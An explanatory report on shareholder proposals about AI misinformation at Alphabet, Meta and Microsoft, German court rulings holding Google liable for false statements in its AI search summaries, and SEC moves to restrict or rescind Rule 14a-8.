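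There is even less evidence of an effect at Meta and Alphabet. Before the 2024 votes, Open MIC complained that neither company reported on how well it kept its promises about AI. The group's news page lists no concession from either company since then, although Open MIC has quickly announced agreements with other companies. Meta and Alphabet may have published relevant information that the group did not claim as a success, but that alone would not show that the campaign worked.

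Both companies also had other reasons to disclose more. Meta and Google were among the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a US privacy group. The commitments included security testing before release and sharing information on how to manage AI risks. The filers announced their proposals at Meta and Alphabet six months later, so any reports on testing or risk management after that could have resulted from the commitments rather than the campaign.

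Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, 16 months after its shareholders first voted on the misinformation proposal, but there is no public evidence that Open MIC had anything to do with it. The filers had asked for a report on misinformation, not a new committee. Alphabet later cited the committee as a reason to reject a different filer's proposal.

Open MIC was evidently not satisfied, since it supported another misinformation proposal at Alphabet in 2026.

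### What investors got by withdrawing proposals

Open MIC and its allies have clearer results from proposals they withdrew. Open MIC lists several agreements from before the misinformation campaign.

| Company | Who filed | What the company agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Coalition led by Azzad | Report more clearly on apps it removes at governments' request |
| Interpublic, then owner of the data broker Acxiom | Open MIC | Publish a statement on data ethics and privacy |
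| Microsoft | Group of investor advocates | Disclose more about its lobbying and whether it fits the company's values |
| Salesforce | Whistle Stop Capital | Extend a California law's limits on secrecy clauses to all its US employees |

The link between pressure and result is stronger here, because investors dropped each proposal after the company agreed to something specific. But the descriptions of these agreements come from Open MIC, which has an interest in presenting them as successes. Other factors also contributed. Interpublic faced questions about reproductive health data after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and Salesforce was extending protections that already existed in California law.

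Of the four agreements, only Interpublic's clearly came from Open MIC's own filing. That proposal asked for a report, but the company published a statement instead. Only Salesforce's agreement changed how a company treats people, rather than what it discloses.

Investors reached a more ambitious agreement with Microsoft, but much went wrong afterward. They had filed three proposals about the company's lobbying, its surveillance technology and its contracts with government agencies, including US immigration enforcement (ICE). Microsoft agreed to commission an independent human rights assessment of its work for law enforcement, immigration authorities and other government customers, and to publish it in 2022. Open MIC reported that Microsoft agreed in response to shareholder requests. The company was already open to such studies, as its 2018 assessment shows, but this one addressed the investors'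 concerns so directly that their pressure probably mattered.

The independent assessment that investors had wanted was late. Open MIC complained about the delay and wanted the report in time for investors to file again if it fell short, since a late report could set them back a year. When the 2023 assessment appeared, Open MIC supported its recommendations but concluded that it did not meaningfully assess Microsoft's responsibility for the harms in question.

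In 2021, Microsoft shareholders approved an earlier Arjuna proposal for a report on the company's sexual harassment policies. Microsoft then commissioned and released the report, which GeekWire credits to the proposal. That vote was also advisory, but the proposal won a majority, which the misinformation proposal never did at Microsoft.

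## Can shareholder pressure govern AI, and will US rules still allow it?

Supporters of shareholder proposals like that they cost little and need no new law. In *Lobby Day*, a set of arguments for investors visiting Congress, McRitchie (2026) calls them a low-cost early-warning system. Each proposal adds about a page to a document the company already sends out and may alert shareholders to a risk before they lose money.

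In 2023, filers in the misinformation campaign warned Microsoft's shareholders that US law might not protect a company from lawsuits over text written by its own AI. In 2026, Vancity pointed to lawsuits over false statements by Google's AI. That May, a Munich court held Google liable for such statements, though under German law. Google already knew about the lawsuits, so Vancity's warning was useful mainly to shareholders who hadn't heard of them.

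A proposal can also start a negotiation. In August 2022, a congregation of Catholic sisters asked Microsoft to report on whether its lobbying matched its principles on subjects including AI. By 16 November, the sisters had withdrawn the proposal in return for a promise of better disclosure, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022). Josh Zinner, who leads the investor coalition Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), argues in an ICCR statement (2026) that 50 years of such talks produced many policies that companies now consider best practice.

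### Do votes of 10% or 20% make boards act?

Open MIC argues that support from 10% of the shareholder vote often leads executives to address an issue, and that many boards treat 20% support as a mandate for dialogue. The research that defenders of shareholder proposals cite does not test either claim.

McRitchie relies on a study of governance proposals by the economists Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe. They found that when such a proposal passed, the company's share price rose 1.3% more than the wider market would explain. Each provision a company adopted added about 2.8% to its value. But governance proposals concern shareholders' own powers, such as removing a company's takeover defences, so investors have a direct financial interest in them. The findings do not show that a report on AI misinformation would raise a company's value.

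The study also measured the effect of passing by comparing proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. Investors are about equally concerned in both cases, so if boards responded only to the level of concern, 49% support would work about as well as 51%. The gain from crossing 50% suggests that a majority has an effect of its own, though boards may still respond in smaller ways to a vote of 20%.

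Proxy access, which lets large shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's ballot, is a more encouraging precedent. It spread from 6 companies to about 800, according to McRitchie. But this is again a governance right, which a board can grant by changing the bylaws, and that is much easier than getting a chatbot to give fewer false answers.

The AI votes at Microsoft do not support the 20% rule either. In 2024, 36% of votes backed a report on the data used to train AI. A year later the NLPC (2025) presented another request for more reporting on the subject, so the 2024 vote had evidently not settled the matter.

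### What shareholders cannot or will not do

Boards usually reply that they already publish enough, which is partly true. But the reply also shows a weakness in the campaign's method, since a company can publish a great deal without changing its products.

Filers could ask for changes to the products instead, but they would probably lose votes because investors are reluctant to overrule boards. At Amazon in 2026, a proposal for an AI advisory council focused on workers won almost no support, according to Glass Lewis. Investors are therefore often most willing to support the requests that require the least of the company.

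A more basic problem is that harm to the public may cost the company very little. Someone who gets a false answer about an election may keep using Google and seeing its advertisements. Open MIC argues that AI falsehoods threaten both Alphabet's finances and society, and fears they could lead to "epistemic collapse", where people can no longer tell what is true. Shareholders who care only about Alphabet's profits have reason to act on the financial risk but not on the risk to society.

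Investors who own shares across the whole economy could lose money on their other holdings if false information damages other businesses or public institutions. This argument has not yet persuaded enough of them to pass a proposal, even at Microsoft, where no founder controls the vote.

Shareholders also cannot file proposals at privately held AI developers. Rule 14a-8 applies to companies with publicly registered shares, so the 2023 filers could ask Microsoft about its partnership with OpenAI but could not file a proposal at OpenAI. Even if a developer goes public, its founders can keep control through multi-class shares.

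Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments, listed in 2020 with special shares that let its founders keep just under half the votes. Investors recently asked it for a human rights impact assessment. A member of one of the congregations behind the request said in a filing by Investor Advocates for Social Justice that 56% of non-insider investors supported it. If the founders cast half of all votes against it, that support would have amounted to only about 28% of the total.

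### How a court in Munich dealt with the same problem

On 28 May 2026, eight days before Alphabet's shareholders rejected Vancity's proposal, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making certain false claims about two publishers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked the publishers to fraud and subscription traps after confusing them with other companies.

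The publishers complained on 2 February. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the publishers to an online form. By the time the court ruled, the overview had changed and now warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context. The court still issued an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

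The legal reasoning matters more than the fine. German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the Munich court treated AI Overviews differently because Google's system had combined its sources into new claims that appeared in none of them. The court therefore considered the claims Google's own. Search engines had lighter duties because the internet would be unusable without them, but users can manage without an AI summary. The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers themselves.

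Another German court soon followed this reasoning. In August 2026 a doctor in the Aachen region discovered that Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers to searches, had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to him. Google refused to act on his complaint. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the Aachen court banned the statements on 24 September, less than four weeks after he learned of them. The court noted that Google could have found the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

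Compared with an advisory vote, these orders were fast and binding, but they covered only specific statements about the people and companies that sued. A false claim about the date of an election might mislead thousands of voters without giving any of them a similar case. The Munich court's order also did not require Google to publish how often its summaries are wrong. Google responded that the "overwhelming majority" of its AI Overviews are accurate, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). An error rate would let shareholders check that claim, although Vancity's proposal did not explicitly ask for one.

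Lawsuits could also help the shareholder campaign by making falsehoods more expensive for the company. Vetrugno argues that rulings like the one in Munich make control over AI systems a matter for boards, even if directors cannot understand every output. But that ruling is not final. Google said in June that it would appeal, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to consider related questions in a separate case from Hamm.

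### SEC staff stop answering

Companies that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal used to wait for SEC staff to answer their no-action requests. In August 2025, Microsoft asked to exclude a proposal by the investor John Chevedden for an independent board chair, but a US government shutdown began before staff replied. Microsoft left the proposal out anyway in October, which Manifest's *Microsoft Shareholder Proposal No Action SEC* describes as a break with longstanding best practice. Chevedden responded with an exempt solicitation urging shareholders to vote against the chair of the board's governance committee, according to *shareholder proposal strategies during government shutdown or post shutdown bottleneck*, a client note from the law firm BCLP.

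In November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop answering most no-action requests for the coming season. A company still had to notify the SEC when it excluded a proposal, but a filer who disagreed would generally have to go to court. A lawsuit could easily cost small investors more than their shares were worth.

Glass Lewis counted twelve attempts by Amazon to exclude shareholder proposals in 2025. SEC staff agreed with Amazon on five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Glass Lewis attributes much of the difference to the lack of SEC review, which seems plausible, though Amazon may also have chosen proposals that were easier to exclude.

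Alphabet and Meta made little use of the change. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice in each year, while Meta went from two to none. Their founders can outvote any proposal, so the companies may see less reason to argue over what appears on the ballot.

### Could Alphabet exclude a similar proposal in 2027?

If the current rule survives, Alphabet could probably exclude another misinformation proposal because the last one won too few votes. Rule 14a-8 lets a company leave out a proposal on substantially the same subject as one its shareholders rejected recently. The required level of support depends on how often they have voted on the subject in the previous five calendar years:

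- after one vote, at least 5%
- after two votes, at least 15%
- after three or more votes, at least 25%

Only the most recent vote has to meet the threshold, and only if it took place in the previous three calendar years. Counting the campaign's own proposals, the position for 2027 would be:

| Company | Votes since 2022 | Latest certified vote | Threshold | Could the company exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
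| Alphabet | 2 | 9.3% | 15% | Probably |
| Meta | 1 | 16.7% | 5% | No |
| Microsoft | 2 | 18.67% | 15% | No |

At Alphabet, the threshold depends on whether the 2024 and 2026 proposals concerned substantially the same subject. The first was about the risks of generative AI, while the second sought an outside assessment of ways to reduce false information on the platform. A filer could argue that these are different enough to count separately. The 2026 proposal would then need to meet only the 5% threshold, which it did.

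That argument would probably fail. The test concerns the subject rather than the exact request, and both proposals have nearly the same title and rely mainly on the dangers of generative AI. Alphabet could then exclude similar proposals through 2029, after which the 2026 result would no longer count. The 17.61% vote in 2024 would not help the filers. Before the SEC raised the thresholds in 2020, the second was 6%, which the 2026 proposal would have cleared.

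The thresholds are especially hard to meet at companies with dual-class shares because the rule uses certified votes. If all of Alphabet's Class B shares opposed a proposal and turnout matched that of 2026, the proposal would need about 47% of outside votes to reach 15% overall, and about 78% to reach 25%.

### The proposal to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 entirely. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) argues that Congress never authorised the agency to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on. He thinks this should be left to the state where a company is incorporated and to the company's governing documents. He rejects adjusting the rule further because that would keep the SEC involved in the same decisions. He also argues that the federal rule has discouraged states from developing their own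 rules, and that states competing to attract companies would produce better ones.

Atkins says shareholders could still make proposals. But no US state currently requires companies to publish them, according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Unless states acted quickly, access would depend largely on company bylaws, which boards can often change without a shareholder vote. States competing for companies might also prefer rules that suit management. More than a dozen state treasurers told the SEC that the changes would suppress shareholder governance.

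The SEC estimates that rescission would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, McRitchie reports. At that average, Alphabet's ten shareholder proposals in 2026 would have cost it about $490,000, which is very little for a company its size. The SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits, which are hard to price, but leaving them out makes rescission look better than it may be. McRitchie wants the SEC at least to start again with an analysis that counts both costs and benefits. Even if that analysis showed the rule was useful, it would not answer the legal objection that the SEC has no power to make it.

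A second change would affect shareholder proposals that are not on the company's ballot. Most investors vote before the meeting by returning a proxy card, which authorises someone else, usually management, to cast their votes. Under the proposed amendment to Rule 14a-4, management could also use those proxies to vote on proposals missing from the card, unless the shareholder ticked a box to prevent it.

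If Arjuna lost its place on Microsoft's ballot and presented its proposal at the meeting instead, Microsoft could vote against it on behalf of every shareholder who had returned a proxy card with the opt-out box blank. Many of them might never have heard of the proposal, so the result would be a poor measure of investors' views. Atkins argues that the box gives shareholders more control, because the present rule doesn't let them opt out when management has this authority. Much depends on the default, and the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) lists reversing it as an alternative, so that a blank box would withhold the authority.

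Filers could send out their own proxy materials, but they would have to pay for them. In a separate proposal, the SEC (2026) also plans to stop accepting notices of exempt solicitation, a cheaper way to reach other investors. Arjuna filed one at Microsoft in 2023, and Open MIC filed one at Alphabet after the board opposed the misinformation proposal, according to Open MIC's *Artificial Intelligence*. Campaigners could still publish the same arguments on their own websites, but investors would no longer find them among the company's official filings.

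The comment period on rescission closed on 20 November. As of 1 December the SEC had not taken a final vote, and McRitchie thought one could come before the 2027 proxy season. McRitchie wants the current rule to cover proposals that investors have already submitted, and is urging Congress to hold hearings and, if necessary, overturn the decision or establish a right to file proposals in federal law. Even some supporters of rescission want a federal statute.

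### Conservative filers want access too

The NLPC, which often opposes progressive investors on other issues, started defending access to the ballot months before the SEC published its plan. Before a 1 May deadline, it filed a proposal asking Procter & Gamble to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals. It filed similar ones at Microsoft and Oracle, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026) in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*.

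Microsoft agreed in a settlement to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027, Holloway (2026) reported in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, a week after the SEC's announcement. The NLPC has a clear interest in the agreement because its proposals on AI training data have won more support than Open MIC's proposals on misinformation.

If the agreement covers all shareholders, Open MIC's partners could file again at Microsoft for the 2027 meeting even if the SEC rescinded the rule. Their last result there was high enough to refile under the present thresholds. The agreement does not bind Alphabet or Meta.
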